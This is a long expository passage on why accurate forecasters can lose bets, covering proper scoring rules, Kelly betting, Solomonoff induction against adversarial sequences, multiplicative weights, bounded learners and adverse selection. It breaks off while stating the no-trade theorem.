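# Why accurate predictors can lose bets against other agents

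## Forecasts, bets and the usual link between them

A probabilistic forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or program assigns to an event before anyone knows the outcome. Statisticians score such forecasts against the outcomes, and gamblers and traders try to make money from them. Forecast scores and betting profits measure the same skill in one well-studied setting, where a bettor's long-run growth in wealth exactly equals the margin by which the bettor's forecasts beat the market's. This link fails in other settings, where a forecaster with an excellent record can lose steadily to people who set the prices, choose which bets to offer, or can work out what the forecaster is about to do.

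Researchers in statistics, economics, learning theory and decision theory have studied parts of this problem. They often call the forecaster a learner because it revises its forecasts as outcomes come in.

### Grading a forecast

Scoring the forecast "the chance of rain in Denver tomorrow is 0.6" as right if it rains and wrong if it does not discards most of its information. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combined two reports, 0.3 and 0.8, using several standard formulas and got answers from 0.55 to 0.86. A yes/no test would count both 0.55 and 0.86 as "yes", but a bettor would stake very different sums on them.

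A scoring rule grades the forecast probability itself. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 0.6 forecast of rain scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if it rains and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so the same forecast scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. Here, higher log scores and lower Brier scores are better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that papers differ on the signs.

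Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score, where lower is better, if the true chance is t and the forecast is p, the expected score is t(1 − t) + (p − t)², which is smallest at p = t. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper, such as one that awards forecasters a score equal to the probability they gave the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes 0.6 expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 1, so exaggerating improves the expected score.

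A proper score gives people a reason to forecast honestly only if their reward is proportional to it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, draws on years of football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. He observes that if only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place near the end have a reason to announce probabilities more extreme than their true ones.

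Under every proper scoring rule, the true probability is the best forecast. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Anyone who claims that a learner "forecasts better than the market" therefore needs to say which scoring rule they mean.

### Calibration, mixtures and regret

Calibration is a different test, which a forecaster passes if events forecast at x per cent happen about x per cent of the time. For example, it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. The statistician A. P. Dawid warned in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good, since a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is also calibrated.

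Suppose that half of all days carry a 0.5 chance of rain and half carry a 0.1 chance. An informed forecaster gives the correct chance each day and averages a Brier score of 0.17. A lazy forecaster says 0.3 every day and averages a worse score, 0.21. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their scores differ in what Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, call refinement, which depends on how well the forecaster sorts the days into groups. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, and Foster and Hart show that the same split holds for every proper rule. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that even a forecaster who knows nothing can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes.

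A common type of learner, the Bayesian mixture, averages the forecasts of many hypotheses, weighting each by its prior probability and its past success. For example, if one hypothesis always assigns an event probability 0.8, another always assigns it 0.4, and the two have equal weight, the mixture forecasts 0.6. If the event happens, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, and the next forecast is about 0.67. Solomonoff induction extends this to all computable hypotheses.

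The standard guarantee for a mixture limits its regret, which is how much better the best fixed strategy in some comparison class would have scored on the same sequence of events. If an event happens in 7 rounds out of 10 and the learner forecasts 0.5 each time, its total log score is −6.93. The best constant forecast, 0.7, would have scored −6.11, so the regret is 0.82. The probability that a mixture assigns to the whole sequence of outcomes is a weighted sum of the probabilities its hypotheses assign. That sum is at least w times the probability assigned by any one hypothesis, where w is that hypothesis's starting weight. The mixture's total log score is therefore at most ln(1/w) below that hypothesis's. With two equally weighted hypotheses, the shortfall never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however long the sequence runs and whoever chooses the outcomes.

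Calibration also provides a regret guarantee. Foster and Hart consider a person who treats each forecast as true and takes the best action given it. This person's regret, measured against the best rule that assigns an action to each forecast value, exactly equals the calibration score computed from their payoffs. If the forecasts are calibrated, no such rule would have done better. This is a strong reason to trust them, but the guarantee only compares the person with strategies that see the same forecasts, and someone else in a market may have more information.

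### From a forecast to a bet

A binary contract pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Its betting price, q, is what it costs to buy. At q = 0.5, a contract on rain costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. People often read q as the market's probability. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, calls this reading popular but incorrect, because prices generally differ from the traders' average belief. The discussion that follows only needs q to be the contract's price, though it will be useful to score q as if it were a forecast.

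J. L. Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) gives a rule for how much a learner with forecast p should buy. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before anyone else, with some errors. Staking everything on each message maximises the gambler's expected wealth, but is certain to bankrupt him eventually. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth. He does so because repeated bets multiply wealth, and logarithms turn the product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. Kelly was explicit that this has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

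The derivation is easiest if the learner divides all its wealth between the two outcomes, a fraction a on the event and 1 − a against it, with the opposite contract costing 1 − q. If the event happens, each unit of wealth becomes a/q. If it does not, each unit becomes (1 − a)/(1 − q). Choosing a = q leaves wealth unchanged either way, so money spread in that proportion is simply money held back. The expected log growth, by the learner's own forecast, is

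p ln(a/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

= [p ln a + (1 − p) ln(1 − a)] − [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

The learner's choice a appears only in the left-hand bracket, and that bracket is the expected log score of somebody who believes p and reports a. The log score is proper, so the maximum is at a = p. Kelly marked the result with an exclamation mark: the gambler ignores the posted odds in dividing up the money. Kelly betting therefore multiplies wealth by

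p/q if the event happens, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

A learner with p above q spends a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of its wealth on contracts and keeps the rest as cash. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, it spends a fifth.

The logarithm of p/q is ln p − ln q, the learner's log score minus the log score of the price, and the same holds for the other outcome. Adding up over many rounds gives the identity that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, use to study whole markets:

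final wealth = starting wealth × exp(learner's total log score − price's total log score).

This is the usual link between forecasts and bets, and no other scoring rule has this relation to a Kelly bettor's bankroll. The link also turns the regret bound into a bound on the bettor's wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that a bettor who is unsure of its edge should mix two forecasters, itself and the market price, with weight one half on each. A bettor who uses the price as its forecast neither gains nor loses money. The mixture's log wealth can trail that bettor's by at most ln 2, so the mixture can't lose more than half its wealth.

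### A worked example at even odds

Let the price be 0.5 and the learner's forecast 0.6. Each bet multiplies wealth by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it does not. What the learner earns depends on the true chance t, and the expected log growth is

D(t, q) − D(t, p), where D(t, x) = t ln(t/x) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − x)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the log score a forecaster expects to lose by reporting x when the true probability is t. Growth is the price's error minus the learner's error. The last column below shows what a stake of 100 becomes after 100 bets if the event happens exactly as often as its true probability implies.

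| True chance | Error of the price (0.5) | Error of the learner (0.6) | Log growth per bet | 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0201 | 0 | +0.0201 | 749 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | −0.0001 | 99 |
| 0.54 | 0.0032 | 0.0074 | −0.0042 | 66 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.0204 | −0.0204 | 13 |

In the row for 0.54, the learner was right to buy, because the event was more likely than the price implied. It still loses a third of its bankroll, because it sized its bets as if the probability were 0.6, which is further from 0.54 than the price of 0.5 is. Had it forecast 0.54, it would have staked 8 per cent of its wealth each time and grown by 0.003 per bet. MacKay warns that, in practice, growth falls quickly for a gambler who overestimates the edge. A common remedy is to bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting on a forecast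 moved towards the price. Betting half the Kelly amount here means acting on a forecast of 0.55, which brings growth back to +0.003 per bet.

This learner typically loses money, but its expected wealth grows. At a true chance of 0.54, each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1.016, so a learner who starts with 100 has an expected wealth of about 489 after 100 bets. Across many such learners, a few very lucky ones hold most of the money, and the median learner has about 66. A learner with the same forecast who spent one dollar a week on contracts and never reinvested would expect to gain 8 cents each time. Kelly discusses such a gambler, whose wife allows him a dollar a week, and concludes that he should maximise expected profit. The identity between log score and wealth holds only for bettors who reinvest and scale their stakes to their wealth.

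A forecaster profits from betting only by being more accurate than the price. MacKay's head of department submitted probabilities inferred from the bookmakers' odds throughout the York tournament and was second with a few games to go. The forecasts were excellent, but they would have won nothing from those bookmakers, since p = q in every match. The lazy weather forecaster would lose money despite being perfectly calibrated. If the market correctly prices rain at 0.5 or 0.1 and this forecaster bets using 0.3 every day, the loss averages 0.10 in log-wealth per bet, which leaves about an eighth of the money after 20 bets.

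### What the link takes for granted

The wealth identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chooses. But concluding that a learner will make money because it forecasts well requires four assumptions about the other agents.

- **Prices do not depend on the learner.** The derivation lets the learner buy any quantity at q. Kelly's gambler likewise bets "at the original odds" even though he has the results. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume traders who ignore their own effect on the price. On a real exchange a large order uses up the cheapest offers and pays more for the rest, a cost that Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, call liquidity loss.
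- **The learner may bet any amount, or nothing.** Kelly names control over the amount, together with reinvestment, as an essential requirement of his theory. A learner with p = q protects itself by staying out. If the rules force it to take a side for a fixed stake, a hair's breadth between p and q decides a whole dollar.
- **The bets on offer carry no information about the outcome.** The learner uses the same p before and after it sees the offer. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster (one whose odds obey the probability axioms, so that no Dutch book can trap him) must expect to be calibrated on any subset of days chosen using only what he knew beforehand. The theorem fails if the choice may depend on the outcome. A counterparty who knows more than the learner, and offers bets accordingly, makes that kind of choice.
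- **Nobody acts on a prediction of the learner.** In the table the true chance stays put while the forecast varies. If someone can compute the forecast in advance and arrange the outcome to suit, t becomes a function of p, and asking how close p is to "the" true chance no longer has a fixed answer.

At least one of these assumptions fails in a strategic environment, where other agents choose prices, bets or actions to pursue their own goals, possibly by predicting the learner.

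## Universal predictors that lose simple betting games

Solomonoff induction scores as well as any forecasting program that anyone could write, apart from a fixed penalty, on any sequence of events. This does not guarantee that it wins bets. In one very simple game, it can lose a dollar on every round forever, while a player who makes the same guess every time breaks even.

### A mixture of all programs

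The learner watches a stream of bits (0s and 1s) and, before each one, gives a probability that it will be a 1. Its hypotheses are computer programs that make the same kind of forecast. One program might predict the alternating sequence 010101… with certainty, and another might give every bit a probability of 1/2. Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the method in 1964, gave more weight to shorter programs. In the usual version, a program L bits long starts with weight 2^−L, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. The learner then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, like any other Bayesian mixture.

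An equivalent description feeds random bits to a universal computer as its program and asks how often the output begins with the bits seen so far. The forum post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* calls the equivalence of the two descriptions the tricky part. Once that is settled, the learner has the same regret guarantee as any other mixture. If M(x) is the probability that the mixture gives to the whole observed sequence x, and μ(x) is the probability given by a hypothesis with starting weight w, then

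M(x) ≥ wμ(x),

so the mixture's total log score trails the hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w). For a 100-bit program the limit is 100 ln 2, or 69.3, which over a million rounds comes to 0.00007 per round.

The bound holds for every possible sequence of bits, including those no program can generate, as Sterkenburg (2026) states in *Solomonoff Induction*. This matters because critics of the method often object that the universe might not be computable. Dai (2009) raised that objection in a mailing-list discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff induction only has to match computable forecasters, and that a person who reasons by computation is one of them, whatever the universe is like. Dai accepted that such a person could not beat it by more than a constant in a forecasting contest, and then proposed a contest with different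 payoffs.

### Three games on the same bits

A smaller mixture illustrates the effect of the payoffs. It gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to Laplace's rule, which forecasts a 1 with probability (1s so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). The learner guesses 1 if its forecast is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. An opponent who knows the mixture and the guessing rule sets each bit to the opposite of the learner's guess.

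The first forecast is 0.5, so the learner guesses 1, but the bit is 0. Laplace's rule now gives 1/3, the coin still gives 1/2, and the mixture forecasts 0.417. The learner therefore guesses 0, but the bit is 1. After one 0 and one 1, the forecast returns to 0.5, so the learner guesses 1 again, and the bit is 0. The bits keep alternating, and every guess is wrong.

| Rounds | Total log score behind a fair coin | $100 bet at even odds, with a budget | Forced $1 guesses |
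|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | $56.22 | −$100 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | $50.63 | −$10,000 |

In the log-score game, a player's total is the sum of its log scores from each round. The learner does worse than a coin because it slightly favors the wrong outcome every other round, but its total shortfall never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

In the budget game, the player divides a bankroll between 0 and 1 before each bit. The money on the correct bit doubles and the rest is lost. *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (2008) uses the same game to explain its subject, the functions that record a bettor's capital after each string of bits. The identity between log score and Kelly wealth applies here, with the price fixed at 0.5. After n rounds, a starting dollar has become 2^n times the probability that the player's stakes, read as forecasts, gave to the whole sequence. Multiplying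 both sides of M(x) ≥ wμ(x) by 2^n therefore gives

the mixture's wealth ≥ w × the wealth of any computable bettor.

The mixture behaves as if it gave each strategy a share w of its money at the start and never moved any between them. If a 10-bit strategy turns one dollar into a million, the mixture has at least 1/1,024 of that, or $977. The constant can be large, since a strategy that takes 100 bits to write down could end up 10³⁰ times richer than the mixture. The guarantee also requires the learner to stake in proportion to its forecasts. A learner that tried to maximise its expected dollars would stake everything whenever its forecast differed from 0.5, and the opponent would bankrupt it the first time it did so.

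The forced-guess game removes that flexibility. On each round the player must name a bit, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. The learner loses every round. One of the players "always 0" and "always 1" wins each round and the other loses, so their totals add up to zero and at least one of them is not behind after any round.

Solomonoff induction loses in the same way. Dai imagined an opponent with a hypercomputer (a machine that can carry out uncomputable calculations) who works out the learner's guess and shows the opposite bit. He compared the learner with a player who always guesses 0. Whenever the learner guesses 1, the bit is 0 and the other player gains two dollars relative to the learner. The other player's lead grows without limit because this happens infinitely often. If the learner settled on guessing 0, every bit from then on would be 1, and it would soon learn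 that.

### Tiny errors at a dollar each

The learner's forecasts on these bits are reasonable. Suppose it gives the bit that actually comes a probability of ½ − e. Its log score is then worse than the coin's by at least 2e. The total shortfall is at most ln(1/w), where w is now the coin's starting weight, so the errors e add up to at most ½ ln(1/w). If the coin's program is 10 bits long, this is at most 3.5, even over infinitely many rounds. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero and the forecasts must approach one half, which is the right forecast when the outcome always goes against the bit the learner favours.

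The small mixture's forecast for round 10,000 is 0.4999994. The penalty for this error is about a millionth in the log-score game, and hardly any money changes hands in the budget game. In the forced-guess game, the predictor loses a full dollar, as it would with a forecast of 0.01. When Yudkowsky discussed Dai's game, he predicted that the forecasts would move closer and closer to 50 per cent. He compared the game to a series of doors behind which someone places a lady or a tiger so as to make every choice wrong.

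Small forecast errors can lose a bettor points even in a game that needs no hypercomputer. Commenters on the forum post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* discussed a bet on a fair coin that wins 1 point for heads and loses 1.000001 for tails. A Solomonoff learner would accept this losing bet only finitely often, because the fair coin is one of its hypotheses, though one commenter suspected it would accept infinitely often. The learner accepts only when its forecast of heads exceeds 0.50000025. A forecast that is off by d scores worse than the true probability by at least 2d² in expected log score, and the expected total of these shortfalls is at most ln(1/w), where w is the coin's starting weight. If that weight is one half, the expected number of bad bets is at most 5.5 trillion, and the expected loss is at most 2.8 million points. The loss is finite, but the bound is too large to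 reassure a bettor much. If the bet's margin shrinks from round to round, this argument no longer gives a finite limit.

### A computable opponent is enough

The small mixture lost to the pattern 010101… because neither of its hypotheses contains that pattern. Adding a hypothesis that does would only change which sequence beats it. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor loses to some sequence, in a critique of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal inductive logic. Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between requiring a predictor to eventually pick up every computable pattern and requiring it to be computable itself.

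Suppose a computable predictor could learn every computable pattern. We can construct a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor on the bits so far and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This construction, called diagonalisation, is computable because the predictor is, so the bits follow a computable pattern. But the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Its log loss is at least ln 2 per round, while the program that generates the bits would forecast them perfectly, so after 1,000 rounds the gap is at least 693. The bound for mixtures still holds, but it doesn't cover this program, which is not in the mixture.

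Solomonoff induction escapes the argument only because it is uncomputable. A sequence that contradicts all its guesses must also be uncomputable, since otherwise the mixture would contain the program that prints the sequence and would learn it. Sterkenburg asks whether both requirements can be met under a weaker kind of computability. In the version of the theory that Leonid Levin made rigorous, a program can approximate the probability of any whole sequence from below, with estimates that only rise. The learner's forecasts are ratios of two such probabilities, and a second construction shows that the forecasts cannot be approximated in this way.

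Suppose a program could approximate the learner's forecasts from below. We could then feed the learner 1s until the program finds that the forecast of another 1 is above one half, insert a 0, and repeat. Each wait must end, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the learner would learn it. The full sequence is therefore computable, yet the learner favours a 1 just before each of the infinitely many 0s, which contradicts the guarantee that it learns computable sequences. So the forecasts can only be approximated by estimates that may go up or down, with no way to tell how close they are. Anyone using them has to decide when to stop calculating. If a program decides, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's opponent can beat.

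Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* examines how computing power affects a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose a bit after seeing the other's earlier bits but not its current one. The predictor wins if the bits match, and otherwise the evader does. Hibbard proved that for any computable time limit, there is a predictor that wins every round from some point on against any evader that works within the limit, and an evader that does the same against any predictor within it.

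On round n + 1, the winning predictor runs every evader program up to n bits long for the permitted time, keeps those that reproduce the evader's moves so far, and copies the next move of the first one in alphabetical order. Once n is large enough, the true evader is among the programs it runs. Any program ahead of the true evader is dropped after its first wrong move, so the predictor makes only finitely many errors. The winning evader is the same program with its output reversed. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race, which a player wins by having enough computing power to simulate every possible opponent.

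He also ran the game with simple programs that stored their opponent's habits in lookup tables. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the memory and kept it. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the winner of each round received a larger table and the loser a smaller one, so much of the instability was built into the experiment. The contest became stable when the programs made random moves more often.

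### Guessing at random

A player who tosses a fair coin before each guess wins half the rounds on average against any opponent who cannot foresee the tosses. But this player also wins only half the rounds against a sequence of all 0s. The method of multiplicative weights protects the player from the opponent while still letting the player learn. According to Christos Papadimitriou in *Hard to believe*, an introduction to the algorithm, computer scientists have discovered and forgotten the method five times.

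The learner starts with N strategies, each with weight 1. On each round, it picks one with probability proportional to its weight and follows that strategy's guess. Once the bit is known, the learner multiplies the weight of every strategy that guessed wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. A strategy that makes m mistakes ends with weight e^(−ηm).

The proof resembles the one for mixtures, since it also compares a total with one of its parts. If strategies holding a share r of the total weight guess wrong on some round, the learner's chance of a mistake on that round is also r. The total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − r + re^−η, which a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows is at most e^(−ηr + η²/8). The total began at N, and after T rounds it is still at least the weight of the best strategy. Taking logarithms of both facts and rearranging gives

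expected mistakes ≤ m + (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

where m now counts the best strategy's mistakes. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the last two terms as small as possible, and their sum is then √(T ln N / 2).

If the two strategies are "always 0" and "always 1" and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.024. Each mistake then reduces a strategy's weight by 2.3 per cent, and the expected regret is at most about 59 mistakes. The better strategy makes at most 5,000 mistakes, so the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 5,059 and its expected loss is at most about $118, whereas the deterministic learner lost $10,000. If 7,000 of the bits are 0s, the randomising learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 3,059, compared with 5,000 for the coin tosser.

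The bound holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm, the weights and every earlier random choice, but it fails if the opponent can predict the current choice. Hibbard points out that most programs produce their "random" choices by a deterministic calculation, so an opponent with enough computing power can predict them. Some theorists also object to making rational choice depend on access to a source of randomness.

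A learner can still fall further behind its best rival in the forced-guess game than in the log-score game. The forum post *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* asks whether some strategy could stay within a constant of every rival here, as Solomonoff induction does for log scores. None can, even against only two rivals, "always 0" and "always 1". If the bits come from a fair coin, every learner averages 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. One bit usually comes up more often by chance, so the better of the two rivals averages about 40 fewer. That gap grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so no constant can bound it. The post also describes a difficulty with extending multiplicative weights to all the strategies that a program can approximate from below. The resulting learner did not seem to belong to that class, although the post notes that a proof may exist.

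### Should hostile sequences count?

Yudkowsky did not think Dai's game revealed a fault in the forecaster. He suggested that in "non-devilish environments" a limit on forecasting errors should generally also limit bad decisions. A superior intelligence devoted to making one learner wrong is a strange test of that learner. Every deterministic learner fails this test, so it gives no reason to prefer another deterministic learner.

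Sequences that defeat a predictor seem to be rare. For any deterministic predictor, exactly one of the 2^n possible sequences of n bits makes every guess wrong. With 20 bits, this is one sequence in about a million. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learner beats any other on average if all possibilities are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some learners do better than others if simpler possibilities are more likely. Someone who believes that the world is simple might hope to give almost no weight to the sequences that defeat a predictor.

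That hope is reasonable for Solomonoff induction, because no program can print its hostile sequence. It is much weaker for a learner that somebody could build. A program can produce that learner's hostile sequence by running the learner and reversing each guess, and this program is barely longer than the learner's own. A simple learner can therefore be defeated by a simple sequence. Neither the number of hostile sequences nor their simplicity matters when an opponent chooses the bits and profits from the learner's mistakes.

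Yudkowsky asked for a more natural example, and Dai offered one without an adversary. It uses the Busy Beaver numbers, BB(1), BB(2) and so on, which grow faster than any sequence a program can compute. The bit sequence is BB(1) 1s followed by a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, with the argument doubling each time. A bet on 0 earns 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always earns 2^−100 of a point. After the first few 0s, a person who knows the rule should always bet on 1, because the tiny rewards will add up to far more than a point before the next 0 arrives. The person can prove this without being able to compute where that 0 is.

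Dai argues that a Solomonoff learner would do worse. After each 0, it would overestimate the probability of another 0 at positions that are easy to describe, such as twice the length of the last run. If such a position takes fewer than 100 bits to specify, a bet on 0 looks better to the learner than a payment of 2^−100. It would make these bad bets after every run, so its total loss would grow forever.

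The argument is a sketch, and the losses are tiny. There are fewer than 2^100 descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the predictor loses less than a point in total from its mistakes in any one run, spread over an extremely long stretch. Dai describes a variant with slower growth to address part of this concern. His example shows that a good forecaster can bet badly even without an adversary, but the large and steady losses in the forced-guess game still require bits that depend on the learner's guess.

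### A bet the learner cannot simulate

A learner with limited computing power can lose much more than this in an environment that takes no notice of what it does. The example depends on a hash function, which turns one string of bits into another in a way that is quick to compute and extremely slow to reverse. On round i, the environment picks a random string of i bits, the secret. With probability 0.9 it shows the learner the secret's hash, and otherwise it shows an unrelated random string. The learner then chooses between two actions:

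- The safe action pays 0.5.
- The risky action pays 1 if the displayed string is the secret's hash, and 0 if it isn't.

Afterwards the environment reveals the secret and the reward. The risky action earns about 0.9 points on average, so an agent that cannot reverse the hash does best by always choosing it. Over 1,000 rounds, the risky action earns about 900 points, compared with 500 for the safe action.

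Now the choice goes to a cut-down version of Solomonoff induction, a mixture of all programs that run within a time limit proportional to the square of their input length. It predicts everything it will see bit by bit, first the displayed string, then the secret, then the reward. It usually takes the action with the higher expected reward, but occasionally acts at random to keep learning about both actions.

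In the long run, the programs that dominate this mixture treat the displayed string as random. Given the secret, they predict the reward perfectly, because they only have to compute a hash and compare two strings. But they cannot predict the secret from the displayed string, which would require reversing the hash, so they spread their probability almost evenly over all 2^i possible secrets.

The learner computes the value of the risky action by averaging over those forecasts. It finds that almost none of the possible secrets would match, so on round 20 it puts the chance of a match at about one in a million, when the true chance is 0.9. It therefore picks the safe action on that round and on nearly every later one.

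More experience does not correct the mistake. Suppose the learner starts out favouring a crude program that ignores the secret and predicts that the risky action pays 90 per cent of the time. The learner takes the risky action and does well. But on each risky round, this program's log score for predicting the reward is on average 0.33 worse than that of a program that waits for the secret and checks the hash. After 50 such rounds, the odds between them have moved by a factor of about ten million in favour of the hash checker. The learner then switches to the safe action, which is the worse choice, because the log score favours the program that forecasts better even when it is a worse guide to action.

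A calibration check on matches would expose the problem. Before the secret appears, the learner's forecasts imply that a match is nearly impossible, yet matches happen nine times in ten. Training never scores this implied forecast. The log score applies only to forecasts of the secret's bits, which no fast program can predict, and of the reward, which is easy to predict once the secret has appeared.

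This difficulty arises whenever a learner deals with an agent that can do things the learner cannot. Suppose the secret comes from someone who can reverse hashes and usually supplies the right string. The learner can't work out which string this person will supply, but it could still learn that the string is usually right. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A learner that forecasts an expert only by simulating the expert's moves will treat those moves as random and conclude that the expert will probably fail.

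The simplest fix is to forecast the reward directly, before trying to forecast the secret. The risky action has given a reward of 1 about 90 per cent of the time, so a learner that does this expects 0.9 and takes the action. This works because the action here affects only the immediate reward, so the learner does not need to forecast the secret to make its choice.

Another possible repair keeps the secret but changes how programs express their forecasts. A fast program can check whether any given string matches the hash, so it could assign most of the probability to the matching string without finding it. A bit-by-bit forecast rules this out, because the program must predict the secret's first bit before it has a whole string to check. Scoring whole-string forecasts is difficult, however, because it requires a guarantee that a program's probabilities add up to 1. Even with such a forecast,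 a learner that estimated the average reward from a sample of possible secrets would almost certainly miss the matching string.

*Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)* attempts something broader, for learners that forecast the results of long computations. It judges programs on a very sparse set of past questions, so that each program has time to work out the correct answers to earlier ones. Its author marked one step of the proof as wrong.

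It is unclear whether direct reward prediction extends beyond these simple bets. When an action changes what the learner will see and be able to do later, predicting the next reward is not enough to choose well. The learner could instead predict the total reward of each complete plan, but ten successive choices between two actions give 1,024 plans, and thirty give more than a billion, most of which the learner will never have tried. To judge an untried plan, it has to predict the steps in between, any of which may be as hard to predict as the secret behind a hash.

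## Bets offered by people who know more

A learner gives each of two candidates a 50 per cent chance of winning tomorrow's election. A stranger offers the learner a bet that pays $20 if the first candidate wins and costs $10 if the second wins. By the learner's forecast, the bet gains $5 on average. Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, asks whether the learner should accept, and whether the answer changes if the stakes are a thousand times larger. Rischel argues that the answer depends on what the learner can infer from being offered the bet.

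Suppose that a share λ of the people who might offer this bet already know the result, and offer it only when the learner will lose. The rest know nothing and always offer. The learner then receives an offer and wins in ½(1 − λ) of all cases, and receives an offer and loses in ½ of them, so

chance of winning, given an offer = (1 − λ)/(2 − λ).

The average gain from accepting is 10(1 − 2λ)/(2 − λ) dollars, which is negative once λ exceeds one half.

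| Share who know the result (λ) | Chance of winning, given an offer | Average gain per accepted bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +$5.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | +$2.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | $0 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | −$5.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −$10.00 |

Adverse selection makes the chance of an event differ from its chance given that somebody offered a bet on it and somebody else accepted. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated about the first chance and badly wrong about the second. If λ is 0.8 and the learner forecasts 1,000 such elections, its candidate wins 500 of them, as it predicted, but it receives only 100 offers before those wins and 500 before the losses. A Kelly bettor who trusts the 50 per cent forecast stakes a quarter of its wealth on each offer, and after ten offers $100 typically becomes about $18.

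The same gap appears when the learner makes the offers and other people choose which to accept. Heicklen's post *Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection* describes this problem and was originally titled "Conditional on Getting to Trade, Your Trade Wasn't All That Great".

One remedy is for the learner to keep a separate forecast for elections on which somebody has offered a bet. After a few dozen offers, it would notice that it wins only one in six of these bets. This works as long as the mix of counterparties stays the same, but the mix is likely to change with the stakes. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) presents a model in which the size of a trade moves the price because it changes what others believe the asset is worth. A stranger offering a $10,000 bet has more reason to have done research than one offering five cents. Rischel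 warns that a learner who adopts the other side's odds after every five-cent offer is hard to exploit by betting but very easy to fool.

The discussion forum LessWrong has a norm that a person should generally either accept a proposed bet or update until the bet no longer looks profitable. Sometimes the right update is to consider the event more likely, even though the bet is still unprofitable. For example, suppose a pot of gold is behind one of a million doors. A host picks the right door and two wrong ones, then points to one of the three at random and offers an even-odds bet that the gold is there. The offer raises the probability for that door from one in a million to one in three, but taking the bet still loses money on average. If the host instead knows where the gold is and offers the bet only to win money, the probability falls to nearly zero. The predictor therefore has to know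 how the host chose the offer before it can learn anything from it.

### Why rational traders might never bet

A learner could protect itself by demanding better odds. With λ at 0.8, it breaks even if it stands to win $50 or lose $10. But few uninformed people would offer five to one on an evenly matched election, so most of the remaining offers would come from people who know the result. Under some conditions, this process ends all betting.

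Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general result of this kind, the no-trade theorem. It concerns a group of traders who each receive some private information. The theorem assumes that:

- Before the information arrives, no trade could make one of them better off without making another worse off.
- None of them likes risk for its own sake.
- They agree on how likely each piece of information would be in each possible state of the world. They may still disagree about how likely the states are.
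- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone is willing. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Under these assumptions, every trader is indifferent between any acceptable trade and no trade. If all traders strictly dislike risk, they do not trade at all.

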